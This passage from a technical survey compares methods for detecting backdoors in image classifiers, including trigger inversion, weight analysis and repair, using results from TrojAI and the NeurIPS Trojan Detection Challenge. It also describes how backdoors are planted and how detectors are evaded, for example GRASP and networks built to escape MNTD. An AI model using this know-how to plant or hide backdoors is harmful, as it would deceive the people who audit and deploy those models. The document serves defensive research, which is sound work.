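The comparison in the BAN paper is more informative about FeatureRE and UNICORN because Xu and colleagues developed neither, and developers tend to know the right settings for their own method. They trained ResNet-18, VGG16 and DenseNet-121 models on CIFAR-10, with 20 models for each combination of architecture and trigger, plus 20 clean models per architecture. The table adds up the results for the three architectures, so every number is out of 60.

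| | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, modified | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 56 | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended noise | 59 | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 27 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BPP | 9 | 11 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

BTI-DBF (2024) uses a mask to split the features, much as BAN does, then trains a network to produce images that differ from the originals only in the suspected backdoor features. The original version had no penalty on the mask's size, and the mask tended to cover all the features. That version detected five of 20 ResNet-18 models with a patch trigger and none with a blended trigger. With the penalty that Xu and colleagues added, it detected 18 with a patch trigger and 20 with a blended trigger.

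UNICORN also flagged a third of the clean models (last row), which makes its detections less reliable. On DenseNet-121, it flagged eight of 20 models with a BPP backdoor and eight of 20 clean ones, so it did not distinguish between the two. Neural Cleanse and TABOR flagged no clean models.

Settings explain some of this. With its default settings, FeatureRE didn't work even on patch triggers, and UNICORN found a "trigger" in every model, including clean ones. Xu and colleagues adjusted both methods but still got worse results than the developers had on the same architecture and dataset. FeatureRE caught 14 of 20 models with patch triggers instead of all 20, and UNICORN flagged six of 20 clean models instead of one. A shortage of clean images can't be the reason, because Xu and colleagues gave both methods about 500, compared with the developers' 100. Neural Cleanse's results hardly differed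 between the UNICORN and BAN papers. An auditor testing an unfamiliar model would also have to adjust the settings, which is hard without other models known to be clean or backdoored.

BAN has the best results in the table, but they come from its developers. The developers also report that BAN flagged all 40 backdoored models and none of the 20 clean ones on two larger datasets with 200 classes each, and that it flagged 18 of 20 models with a clean-label backdoor.

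Outside tests of Neural Cleanse also disagree. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* found that Neural Cleanse almost always failed on deeper networks, even with a small and simple trigger. In the BAN comparison, it detected 38 of 40 DenseNet-121 models with a patch or blended trigger, so depth alone can't explain those failures.

Scanning a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 took 298 seconds with FeatureRE, 77 with BTI-DBF and 56 with BAN. The differences grow with the number of classes. Xu and colleagues estimate that FeatureRE would need more than 400 hours to scan a 200-class ImageNet model, which BAN scanned in about 19 minutes. FeatureRE's developers measured two and a half hours on a similar model, but their version used K-Arm's scheduler, which may account for much of the difference from Xu and colleagues' estimate.

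### Triggers that one kind of search misses

The totals show that FeatureRE and BAN caught models that Neural Cleanse's pixel search missed, though they don't identify which models each method caught. Neural Cleanse caught none of the 60 input-aware models, so it missed all 37 that FeatureRE caught and all 59 that BAN caught. For BPP, BAN caught at least 49 models that Neural Cleanse missed.

Pixel search also catches backdoored models that feature search misses. Neural Cleanse caught all 20 ResNet-18 models with a patch trigger, while FeatureRE missed six of them. On DenseNet-121 models with a blended trigger, FeatureRE missed eight that Neural Cleanse caught. Even BAN missed two ResNet-18 models with blended triggers that Neural Cleanse caught. An auditor who replaced pixel search with an internal method would therefore miss some of the easiest cases. The weight-only detector for vision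 transformers also misses patch triggers.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to how strongly the backdoor features stand out. They kept only the features that the mask had set aside as suspicious and measured the model's loss on the correct labels. The loss was 0.26 for a patch, 2.34 for WaNet and 2.80 for BPP, so a method tuned to find strong features could easily miss the patch. On this account, a trigger needs a strong internal response to work only if it barely changes the pixels.

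Later measurements support only part of that account. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), which two of BAN's developers helped write, measured ten attacks on four datasets. It compared how much each trigger changed the image with how far triggered images stood apart in activation space and how much the backdoor depended on a few conspicuous channels. Across 76 backdoored ResNet-18 models, attacks that changed the image less tended to depend more on conspicuous channels, but the rank correlation was only −0.28. The rank correlation between image change and activation separation was −0.09, practically zero. Patches and blended triggers also left large traces by both internal measures. The claim that patches leave little trace inside the model is therefore too simple, because whether a patch stands out depends on what the auditor measures.

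Their results also show that an auditor shouldn't read too much into a small trace, because a backdoor that the model never properly learned leaves little to find. In 15 of the 76 models, the trigger worked on fewer than 60% of images. This was a particular problem in a small vision transformer, where WaNet's attack success rate (ASR) was 22% and BPP's was 3%. The channel measures are not defined for transformers.

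Pixel search can find a backdoor even when the attack is designed to hide it in the model's activations. Xu and colleagues tested an attack designed to make the activations of triggered and ordinary images overlap, and Neural Cleanse, a pixel search method, still detected 18 of 20 models. It detected none with a second attack, whose trigger varies between images and works only on one source class.

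Pixel search and feature search can both fail on the same models. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that, of 20 models trained to spread the backdoor over many neurons, Neural Cleanse flagged five, while FeatureRE and UNICORN flagged none. The test did not include BAN.

### Richer triggers or internal constraints

FeatureRE and UNICORN allow a much wider range of image changes than Neural Cleanse does and, unlike it, constrain the activations. Either difference could explain the gain. Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately for UNICORN, and one colour filter appears in all their tests. The table shows how often the reconstructed trigger worked on new images.

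| | Without the internal term | With the internal term |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and pattern on pixels (Neural Cleanse) | 64% | 70% |
| Learned representation (UNICORN) | 63% | 92% |

The top row is for ResNet-18, where the full method reached 97%, and the bottom row is for EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, neither part helps much without the other. Adding the internal term to Neural Cleanse raised its detection accuracy on this filter from 52.5% to 55%, which is one more correct answer in 40. Removing the term from UNICORN lowered the average over eight kinds of trigger from 94% to 65%.

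I don't think the test can show that the activations contain information about the trigger that the model's outputs do not.

Without the internal term, the search could still in principle find every trigger that the full method found, so the drop must come from the search itself. It may have settled on a poor solution or fitted the 100 clean images too closely. The internal term combines each triggered image with the activations of other images, which gives the search more varied examples. Wang and colleagues don't report how many clean models the reduced version would flag.

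FeatureRE's tests are less direct. Its accuracy stayed between 90% and 95% when the limit on how far the masked activations may vary rose from 0.10 to 0.50. The method evidently doesn't need these activations to agree closely, but no test removed the limit.

Other methods suggest that a detector can flag a backdoored model without using internal activations, or without describing the trigger. CLIP-Inspector, which uses no activations and only widens the range of image changes it considers, named the right target class in nearly every backdoored model. BAN, which doesn't describe the trigger at all, caught at least 55 of 60 models for every trigger in its developers' comparison. No test has run the two on the same models, and CLIP-Inspector's results are for a different kind of network.

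### From a flagged model to the trigger

In the detection tables, flagging a backdoored model counts as a success even if the method picked the wrong target class. This matters little for a method with few false alarms, but UNICORN found a trigger in a third of the clean models, so it probably also found triggers for the wrong class in some backdoored models.

The methods differ most in what they reveal about the trigger. BAN points to a class and a set of features but gives the auditor no image of the trigger. UNICORN returns a procedure that the auditor can apply to any picture. Its reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 95.6% of new images across 11 combinations of dataset and architecture. For the BPP attack on ResNet-18, they worked on 99%, compared with 56% for Neural Cleanse.

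A reconstructed trigger can activate the backdoor without matching the attacker's trigger. UNICORN's reconstruction of a yellow patch had the right colour and was in the right corner. Wang and colleagues also compared the activations that the real and reconstructed triggers produce, and found a cosine similarity of 0.88 for the patch, 0.80 for WaNet, 0.72 for a colour filter and 0.69 for BPP. These values are hard to interpret without a baseline, because images that a model assigns to the same class tend to have similar activations in late layers. A useful baseline would be the similarity between the real trigger's activations and those of an unrelated adversarial pattern that reaches the same class.

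BTI-DBF has the same difficulty with triggers that cover the whole image. *REFINE* (2025) found that BTI-DBF reconstructed a patch trigger well, but its reconstruction of a blended trigger differed greatly from the planted one.

FeatureRE's mask is also meant to identify the activations that carry the backdoor, and the auditor can test whether it does by flipping the sign of the masked activations, without retraining. In Wang and colleagues' test on a WaNet model, this cut the ASR from 98% to 0.04% and left clean accuracy at 92%. With a mask limited to 1% of the activations, the ASR was still 58%. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test on other models for the BAN paper, flipping disabled the WaNet and input-aware triggers, but the patch and BPP triggers still worked on more than 98% of images. They used FeatureRE's default settings, which had failed to detect patches, so the mask had probably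 missed the activations that carried the backdoor.

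## What the US government's TrojAI programme found

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers who built the detector, the backdoored models or both. The TrojAI programme gave these jobs to different teams. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, paid several teams to write software that could detect backdoors quickly and reliably before anyone deployed a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other test teams built the models and ran the evaluations. The programme started in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover repair and more kinds of model.

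### How the contest worked

NIST split each round's models, about half of them backdoored, into up to three parts. It released one part with labels so that teams could develop their detectors, kept another hidden for scoring, and held back a third to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden models through repeated submissions. Over the programme, including the rounds on language and malware, the testers produced 19,264 models.

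Teams never saw the hidden models. They packed each detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and uploaded it. NIST's server ran the container on each hidden model, without network access, and recorded the detector's estimated probability that the model was backdoored. Nobody could step in to inspect a suspicious result, so the detectors had to be fully automatic. In the August 2022 round, which used object-detection models, they also had to finish each scan within ten minutes.

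The first models classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background, or a filter that changed the colours of the whole picture. Later models had up to four triggers, and some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. NIST made triggers this selective by also adding them to training images where they were supposed to do nothing, and leaving those images correctly labelled.

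Object detectors allowed more kinds of attack. A trigger could delete a box, add one, move it or change its label. In one example, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that zebra but still detect the others in the picture.

NIST also released fewer labelled models over time. Teams had about 1,000 for each of the first four image rounds, but only 288 for the image round in September 2022 and 121 for the object-detection round in February 2023.

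### Cross-entropy and AUROC

At first, the programme ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model a probability $p$ of being backdoored, its score for that model is

$$-\big[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and to beat an early round a team had to get its average down to about half of that.

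Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.999 probability of having a backdoor scores 6.9 for that model, while a probability of 0.9, which also misclassifies it, scores 2.3. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities. In September 2022, one team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over a series of submissions, while its AUROC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. The team had adjusted its probabilities but had barely improved at telling backdoored models from clean ones. The programme later made AUROC its main measure because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

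### Trigger inversion, round by round

Reese and colleagues list results for three teams that used trigger inversion. Purdue University's team developed K-Arm, Ex-Ray and ODSCAN, the research institute SRI developed TopoTrigger, and the third team was from Indiana University. The table shows their AUROC on the image rounds.

| Round | Task | Labelled models released | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
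| 1, June 2020 | Classification | 1,000 | 0.91 | – | – |
| 2, August 2020 | Classification | 1,104 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3, December 2020 | Classification | 1,008 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 4, February 2021 | Classification | 1,007 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 10, August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | – | – |
| 11, September 2022 | Classification | 288 | – | 0.86 | – |
| 13, February 2023 | Object detection | 121 | 0.93 | – | – |

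The best scores stayed above 0.9 through the first four rounds, even though the triggers became more varied. The gaps between teams show that "trigger inversion" covers methods of very different quality. Indiana's August 2020 detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than if it had given a probability of 0.5 for every model.

Although the September 2022 score of 0.86 is lower than the earlier scores, six teams made 96 submissions that passed a quality threshold (an AUROC of at least 0.85), and these averaged 0.92. Some of the strongest results on that round's models came from detectors that never searched for a trigger.

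### Classifying a model from its weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters, without running the model on any images. The detector computes features of the weights in each layer, such as their average, their largest value or the singular values of the weight matrix, and passes them to an ordinary classifier. The classifier learns from labelled models which features separate backdoored models from clean ones. Once it is trained, scanning a new model is usually fast.

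One method in the report uses the weights themselves as features. It subtracts the weights $\theta_0$ of a clean reference model from the weights $\theta$ of the model under test, selects up to 1,000 of the most informative differences, and computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top(\theta-\theta_0)+b)}},$$

where training on labelled models sets $w$ and $b$. The labelled models matter much more than the subtraction. Without the reference model, the AUROC in September 2022 fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but without labelled models there would be nothing to set $w$ and $b$.

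| Round | Trigger inversion | Linear classifier on weights |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022, classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023, object detection | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The same method fell from nearly perfect to chance between the August 2022 and February 2023 rounds. The ODSCAN paper points out that the August round used one dataset and two architectures, which suits a classifier trained on labelled models. The February round mixed several datasets and architectures, so an auditor had few labelled examples of any one kind. A different detector, based on summary statistics of the weights, reached 0.75 in the February round.

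The starting point of training also matters. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of a network's weights but not its behaviour. Suppose two networks have the same pair of neurons, with weights of 0.2 and 0.9 in one and 0.9 and 0.2 in the other. A classifier that compares the weights position by position finds two large differences, even though the neurons are the same. Sorting the weights first removes these differences. For vision transformers trained from random starting weights on traffic signs, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.44 to 0.90.

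On the September 2022 models, sorting instead lowered the AUROC for vision transformers from 0.98 to 0.81. People typically make such models by fine-tuning a public pre-trained network, so the neurons already line up across models, and sorting only discards their positions. The score of 0.98 therefore depended partly on how NIST had made the models. An attacker who trained from scratch, or shuffled the neurons afterwards, could remove this advantage.

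### Why large networks are harder

A team from the International Computer Science Institute compared networks of different sizes while keeping the dataset and trigger type the same. Detecting backdoors from the weights became less accurate as the networks grew. Planting a backdoor in a small network requires large changes to individual weights, whereas in a large network many tiny changes can add up to the same effect, and each is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A large network also yields more features, so the classifier that detects backdoors needs more labelled models to avoid learning coincidental patterns.

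Model size is only part of the explanation. The ICSI team warns that different architectures are not strictly comparable. For example, its September 2022 submissions correctly classified 77% of MobileNet models, the smallest of the three architectures, compared with 88% of ResNet-50 models and 83% of vision transformers.

One simple check doesn't, in principle, need models labelled as clean or backdoored. If a trigger works on pictures of every class, the final layer has to treat a wide range of features as evidence for the target class. In networks whose last activations are never negative, this tends to give the target class unusually large positive weights. The auditor adds up each class's weights in the final layer and looks for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the highest value and the next by the full range. Sums of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 4.0 give 1.7 /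 2.0 = 0.85, which points to the last class. But normal variation differs between architectures, so setting a reliable threshold still requires labelled models. This reasoning also doesn't apply to triggers that work on only one class, which NIST used often.

SRI's detector combined weight analysis with trigger search. It computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on images carrying candidate triggers, then used these gradients to classify the model as clean or backdoored. It achieved an AUROC of 0.90 on the September 2022 models, compared with 0.68 for a similar classifier that used only the weights. In February 2023, the combined method scored 0.51, which is about chance. This may be because the candidate triggers did not activate the backdoors, so the gradients contained no sign of them.

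### Running detectors on another round's models

The testers also wanted to know whether a good detector had learned something general about backdoors or only patterns specific to one round. They ran the detectors that teams had submitted in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the image classification models from all three rounds.

| Detectors submitted by | Own round | Other rounds |
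|---|---|---|
| Purdue, August 2020 | Good | Slight success on December, poor on February |
| SRI, August 2020 | Good | Slight success on both |
| UC San Diego, December 2020 | Good | Poor on both |
| SRI, December 2020 | A little worse than UC San Diego | A little better than UC San Diego on both |
| Purdue, December 2020 | Good | Several good on August, none good on February |
| SRI, February 2021 | Good | Poor on both |
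| Purdue, February 2021 | Good | Some good on August and fair on December |

Many other detectors did badly even on their own round. Among the successful ones, Purdue's became more general with each round, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. SRI's did not, and its February 2021 detectors failed on the two earlier rounds, although those should have been easier.

The test used cross-entropy, so a detector could do poorly either because it could no longer tell backdoored models from clean ones or because it ranked them correctly but gave badly scaled probabilities. If it gave every backdoored model 0.4 and every clean one 0.1, its AUROC would be a perfect 1.0, but its cross-entropy would be 0.51, too high to beat a round. The report gives no AUROC for the cross-round tests, so it is unclear how often bad scaling alone caused the poor results. The distinction matters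 to an auditor because labelled models from the new setting could correct the scale but might not help a detector that can no longer tell the models apart.

The testers also looked for overfitting within a round. Three of Purdue's early submissions in February 2021 did very well on the labelled models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next submission scored worse on the labelled models but better on the hidden ones, and it passed the round. Teams didn't seem to have exploited the leaderboard, since their results on the hidden test models were not much better than on the models NIST had held back.

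A later attempt to run the older detectors on the September 2022 models failed because the software library had changed and the detectors could not load the new files.

### Which models were hard to classify

In another study, the testers examined which properties of a model made detectors misclassify it. For each good detector, they trained a decision tree to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would classify it correctly. They then measured how much each property contributed to the prediction.

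The number of classes had the most consistent effect on accuracy. In September 2022, detectors correctly classified 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the others. In February 2023, they correctly classified 73% of object-detection models with fewer than six classes and 83% of the rest. The study doesn't explain why.

In the September 2022 round, polygon triggers were harder to detect than filter triggers. Accuracy on backdoored models was more than 20% lower when none of a model's triggers was a filter. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm, by contrast, are worse at detecting filters. The difference may arise because many detectors in this round learned from labelled models, and a filter, which changes the whole picture, may leave a clearer trace in the weights.

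Other findings conflict. Models with lower accuracy were harder to classify in February 2021, but those with higher accuracy were harder in September 2022. According to the detailed results for the February 2021 round, triggers were harder to detect when a larger share of the training data contained them, but the summary of the same round lists a smaller share as the difficulty. The testers also had only around 300 models in that round, while the properties allowed about 900 million combinations. These results are better treated as suggestions for new experiments than as rules for auditors.

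Natural triggers made the scoring less certain. NIST tried to limit the problem by training accurate models that were fairly robust to adversarial patterns, so that a pattern that changed many labels would more likely be a planted trigger. This didn't fully work, and teams still needed checks such as Ex-Ray, which raised the accuracy of one of SRI's scanners by 2% to 15%. A search for likely causes in the February 2021 results linked adversarial training to detection performance, although the effect looked small. The testers found a similar link when they probed natural weaknesses with patch attacks.

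An attacker could also accept a backdoor that works only some of the time. The programme studied how to detect backdoors with such low attack success rates in question-answering and language models, but not in image models.

### Repairing image models

In June 2024, the programme opened a round on repairing image classifiers. Its score, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removes by the share of clean accuracy that it keeps:

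$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}.$$

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 10% and clean accuracy from 90% to 87%, its fidelity is 0.89 × 0.97, or about 0.86. For a model with no backdoor, only the accuracy factor counts, so a repair loses points if it lowers clean accuracy.

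SRI's best method gives a separate network the model's activations for an incoming picture and for 300 reference pictures. One version decides whether to reject the incoming picture. The other replaces the picture's activations with corrected ones, from which the model should produce the right label.

| Method | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
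|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the fidelity of correction as 0.97 in their table but 0.94 in the text, without explaining the difference. Both values are well above the fidelity of rejection. Correction has a built-in advantage, because a clean picture that the network wrongly flags can still get the right label, whereas a rejected picture gets no label.

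The result shows that activations can contain enough information to undo a backdoor's effect on a picture. SRI trained the correcting network on 288 models, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 clean and 20 triggered pictures for each, so the result doesn't show that an auditor could undo the effect without knowing some triggers. The method corrects the backdoor's effect each time the model runs, but it doesn't remove the backdoor or identify the trigger.

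The choice of reference pictures also affects the results. In a separate test, replacing them with pictures from outside the model's domain raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 18% to 29% and lowered clean accuracy on backdoored models from 97% to 90%. Including five triggered pictures among the 300 raised the ASR to 26%.

### From the leaderboard to one unfamiliar model

NIST warned on the leaderboard website that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't measure a detector's general quality. The cross-round test supports that warning. The best detectors used labelled models of the same kind as the model being tested, either for training or for choosing a threshold, and an auditor with one unfamiliar model usually has none.

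Even if a detector works as well on the new model as it did in the contest, a positive result can be weak evidence when backdoors are rare. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 might flag 85% of backdoored models and 15% of clean ones. If half of all models are backdoored, as in the contest, 85% of the flagged models are backdoored. If only one model in 100 is backdoored, that falls to roughly 5%.

NIST made the contest models and planted the image triggers by poisoning training data. A real attacker could first study the published detectors and then design a backdoor to evade them. Members of the Indiana team demonstrated this with an attack called GRASP, which changes how sharply the model's output responds to small changes to triggered images. This makes gradient-based trigger searches fail, although the trigger still works.

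Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially once models became larger. They describe weight analysis as faster but dependent on reference models. They report that adapting a detector from images to language or another domain took substantial work. They advise organisations to combine several safeguards, including checks on where data and models come from and monitoring after deployment.

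For a single model, one of the teams suggests using weight analysis as a quick screen and trigger inversion to confirm what it finds. Weight analysis gives the auditor only a probability that the model has a backdoor, whereas inversion reconstructs a trigger that the auditor can paste onto new pictures and test.

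## What two academic competitions showed about detection and localisation

TrojAI's image rounds scored detectors mainly on the probability they assigned to each model having a backdoor. Two academic competitions tested more than detection. In 2022, teams in the Trojan Detection Challenge also had to name the target class and mark the trigger's position. In 2024, a smaller contest tested whether people could recognise a trigger from pictures or words that a tool produced.

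### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023), Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the contest they ran at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They trained 8,000 small networks on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The traffic-sign networks were vision transformers and the rest were convolutional. Every trigger was a pattern of random noise, either placed as a rectangular patch or blended over the whole picture, and it worked on all classes. The organisers designed these backdoors to be harder to detect than ordinary ones.

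The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored. The organisers released a third of the networks with labels so that teams could train detectors on them. Two other tracks each had 2,000 networks, all backdoored, with 500 labelled. In one, teams had to name the target class. In the other, which used only patch triggers, they had to mark the trigger's position and shape. Teams could use the original image datasets but were not allowed to train more backdoored networks, since that would have favoured teams with more computing power.

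The baselines were Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD. MNTD feeds a network optimised images and classifies the network from its outputs. The table shows test scores as percentages. A random guess at the target class would be right about 6% of the time. A dash means the team was not in the top three or the organisers didn't test the baseline.

| | Detection, AUROC | Target class, accuracy | Trigger position, IoU | Final round, AUROC |
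|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exness | 99.98 | 95.5 | 11.1 | 99.7 |
| HRI | 99.5 | 98.6 | 28.4 | – |
| PurdueRutgers | – | 96.2 | 28.1 | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7 | 55.7 | 6.6 | 60.3 |
| ABS | 62.9 | 41.6 | – | 49.0 |
| MNTD | 63.4 | 28.6 | 5.5 | 49.8 |

The Exness team won the detection track. For most networks, it trained a simple model on summary statistics of each layer's weights. PurdueRutgers combined K-Arm with PixelBackdoor, and HRI and Exness also used trigger inversion. Most winning teams used different methods for different datasets and architectures.

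### What an IoU of 28% means

Suppose the trigger is a 6 by 6 pixel square, and a method marks a square of the same size that is two pixels too far right and two too low. The squares share 4 × 4 = 16 pixels and together cover 36 + 36 − 16 = 56, so the IoU is 29%. The method has missed 20 of the trigger's 36 pixels and marked 20 pixels outside it. At Neural Cleanse's IoU of 6.6%, two such squares would share four or five pixels.

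Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning method's marks overlapped the trigger most of the time, so it probably found the right area more often than the exact patch. The average alone doesn't show this, because a method that marked the trigger perfectly in 28% of networks and missed it completely in the rest would score the same.

The track scored only position and shape, so even a perfect IoU would not give the auditor a working trigger. Each pixel of these patches had three colour channels, each randomly switched on or off. An auditor who knew only the outline of a 6 by 6 patch would still have to find all 108 channel values.

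Part of the gap between the tracks comes from the number of possible answers. A detector chooses between two, and the target class is one of at most 100, but a 32 by 32 picture contains 278,784 rectangles. The kind of evidence also matters, because a statistic of the weights can separate backdoored networks from clean ones even if it is unrelated to the trigger's location. That would explain why Exness came first in detection but reached an IoU of only 11%.

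Most of the missing 72 points of IoU are probably real localisation errors. Some may be lost because training can accidentally give a network several triggers, and a method scores badly if it finds one other than the intended trigger. Abad and colleagues describe a backdoor as a region of feature space, and call any image change that reaches this region an alternative trigger. But the networks in the contest behaved normally when shown a wrong pattern, so they should have few alternative triggers.

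### Networks made to evade the baselines

In a fourth track, teams made 200 backdoored digit classifiers that had to escape MNTD and two simpler detectors. The score was the AUROC of whichever detector did best. This was 94.1% for ordinary backdoors, 73.9% for the organisers' own evasive ones, and 49.3% to 54.2% for the top three teams' networks.

These last scores make the networks look a little harder to detect than they were. Teams could improve their scores by pushing a detector's AUROC below 50%, but an auditor could turn an AUROC of 30% into 70% by reversing the detector's answers. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this scoring mistake and report that the winning networks still beat their own networks after they allowed for it.

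For the final round, the organisers used one of these three methods to make 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them backdoored. ABS scored 49.0%, no better than guessing, but two teams reached 100%, one with a neural network that took the classifiers' weights directly as input.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading today's detectors gives little assurance of evading new ones, and the final round supports this. They also suggest that it may be hard to insert a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights. The evidence for that is narrower, since every network in the final round had the same small architecture and training data, and all the backdoors came from one method.

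### Why these detectors do not transfer to one unfamiliar model

A classifier trained on networks labelled clean or backdoored learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. Suppose the largest weight in some layer averages 1.0 in the contest's clean networks and 1.2 in the backdoored ones, with little variation. A threshold of 1.1 then separates them almost perfectly. But a clean model from another company might have a largest weight of 1.3 in that layer because the company trained it for longer. The classifier would flag this model as backdoored, and an auditor could not have predicted the error from the classifier's near-perfect contest score.

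Huster, Lin and colleagues measured how much such detectors depend on familiar examples in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024). They developed the linear classifier that performed unevenly in TrojAI. They attribute its failure in February 2023 to hidden models whose triggers and distribution differed from those of the labelled models.

Huster and colleagues' method needs a separate classifier for each architecture, and each classifier generally needs about 50 labelled models for training. When a TrojAI language round supplied only about 23 per classifier, many did poorly. After they added labelled models from the test set, every classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77.

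A detector's performance drops less when only the trigger changes. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to recognise clothing. They trained the detector on clean networks and networks backdoored with one trigger, either a checkerboard or a watermark, then tested it on the other trigger. The AUROC was 0.83 to 1.0 with the weights sorted and 0.45 to 0.63 without sorting.

An auditor could therefore guess the wrong trigger and still succeed, as long as the rest of the training matched the suspect model's. But the auditor would have to train dozens of models with the same architecture on similar data, some with backdoors and some without. That takes little compute for a digit classifier but could take a great deal for a large model. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer trained the suspect model also can't be sure that the copies match it.

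### Triggers that people can recognise

Random noise is a poor test of whether an auditor understands a trigger, because nobody could describe it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers that people can name. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, to respond to 12 triggers of three types:

| Type | Triggers | What activates the backdoor | ASR |
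|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | A small picture pasted anywhere in the image | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | The whole image redrawn in the style of another picture | 82–100% |
| Object | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | A real object that happens to be in the photograph | 31–43% |

Each trigger had its own target class. A fork in the picture, for instance, led to the label "cicada". Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on images of one class. To plant an object trigger, the researchers relabelled images that already contained the object, about one in 1,500 of the training images. They call these "natural feature" trojans, although they were planted deliberately, unlike the natural triggers discussed earlier. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

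### Attribution maps and an edge detector

Before testing tools that need no triggered images, Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on the easier task of highlighting a patch trigger in images that contained it. They measured the correlation between each method's attribution map and the patch's true position across 100 images in two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

The baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and ignores the model. Most of the 16 methods, including integrated gradients, struggled to beat it. Five did modestly better on average, including plain gradients and LIME, which hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the results. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Occlusion also performed best when Liu, Reiter and Gong compared attribution methods for repairing a model from one misclassified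 image.

The correlation could give accurate maps low scores. If the network recognises the clownfish by its stripes alone, a map that marks only the stripes is right about the model but matches the full patch poorly. Yang and colleagues similarly object that an earlier backdoor benchmark didn't guarantee what had caused the change in prediction. But low scores for accurate maps don't explain why a method that ignores the model does as well as most methods that use it.

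### What people recognised

An auditor usually has no triggered images, so Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that create or select pictures likely to produce the target class. One was TABOR. Four were forms of feature visualisation, which optimises a picture to activate one neuron strongly. Each encoded the picture using either Fourier or CPPN, and visualised either the target class's output or neurons inside the network. A sixth tool optimised an adversarial patch pixel by pixel.

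Two more tools, RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen, produce patches with an image generator, a network trained to make realistic pictures. They adjust the generator instead of the pixels, so the patches tend to look like objects. The last tool, SNAFUE, starts from such patches and searches 265,457 real photographs for ones that produce similar activations in the audited model's second-to-last layer. It discards any that the model already associates with the target class, tests the 300 closest matches and keeps the ten that work best.

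The researchers surveyed 1,000 people, asking them to choose each true trigger from eight options. For each of the nine tools, 100 people saw ten pictures per trigger, and another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each type. Random guessing would give 12.5%.

| Tool | Patch | Style | Object | All 12 triggers |
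|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Target class, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Target class, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
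| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

People recognised the object triggers most often, although these had the lowest attack success rates. They recognised the style triggers least often, although these worked on most or nearly all images. A trigger's attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to how easily an auditor can identify it.

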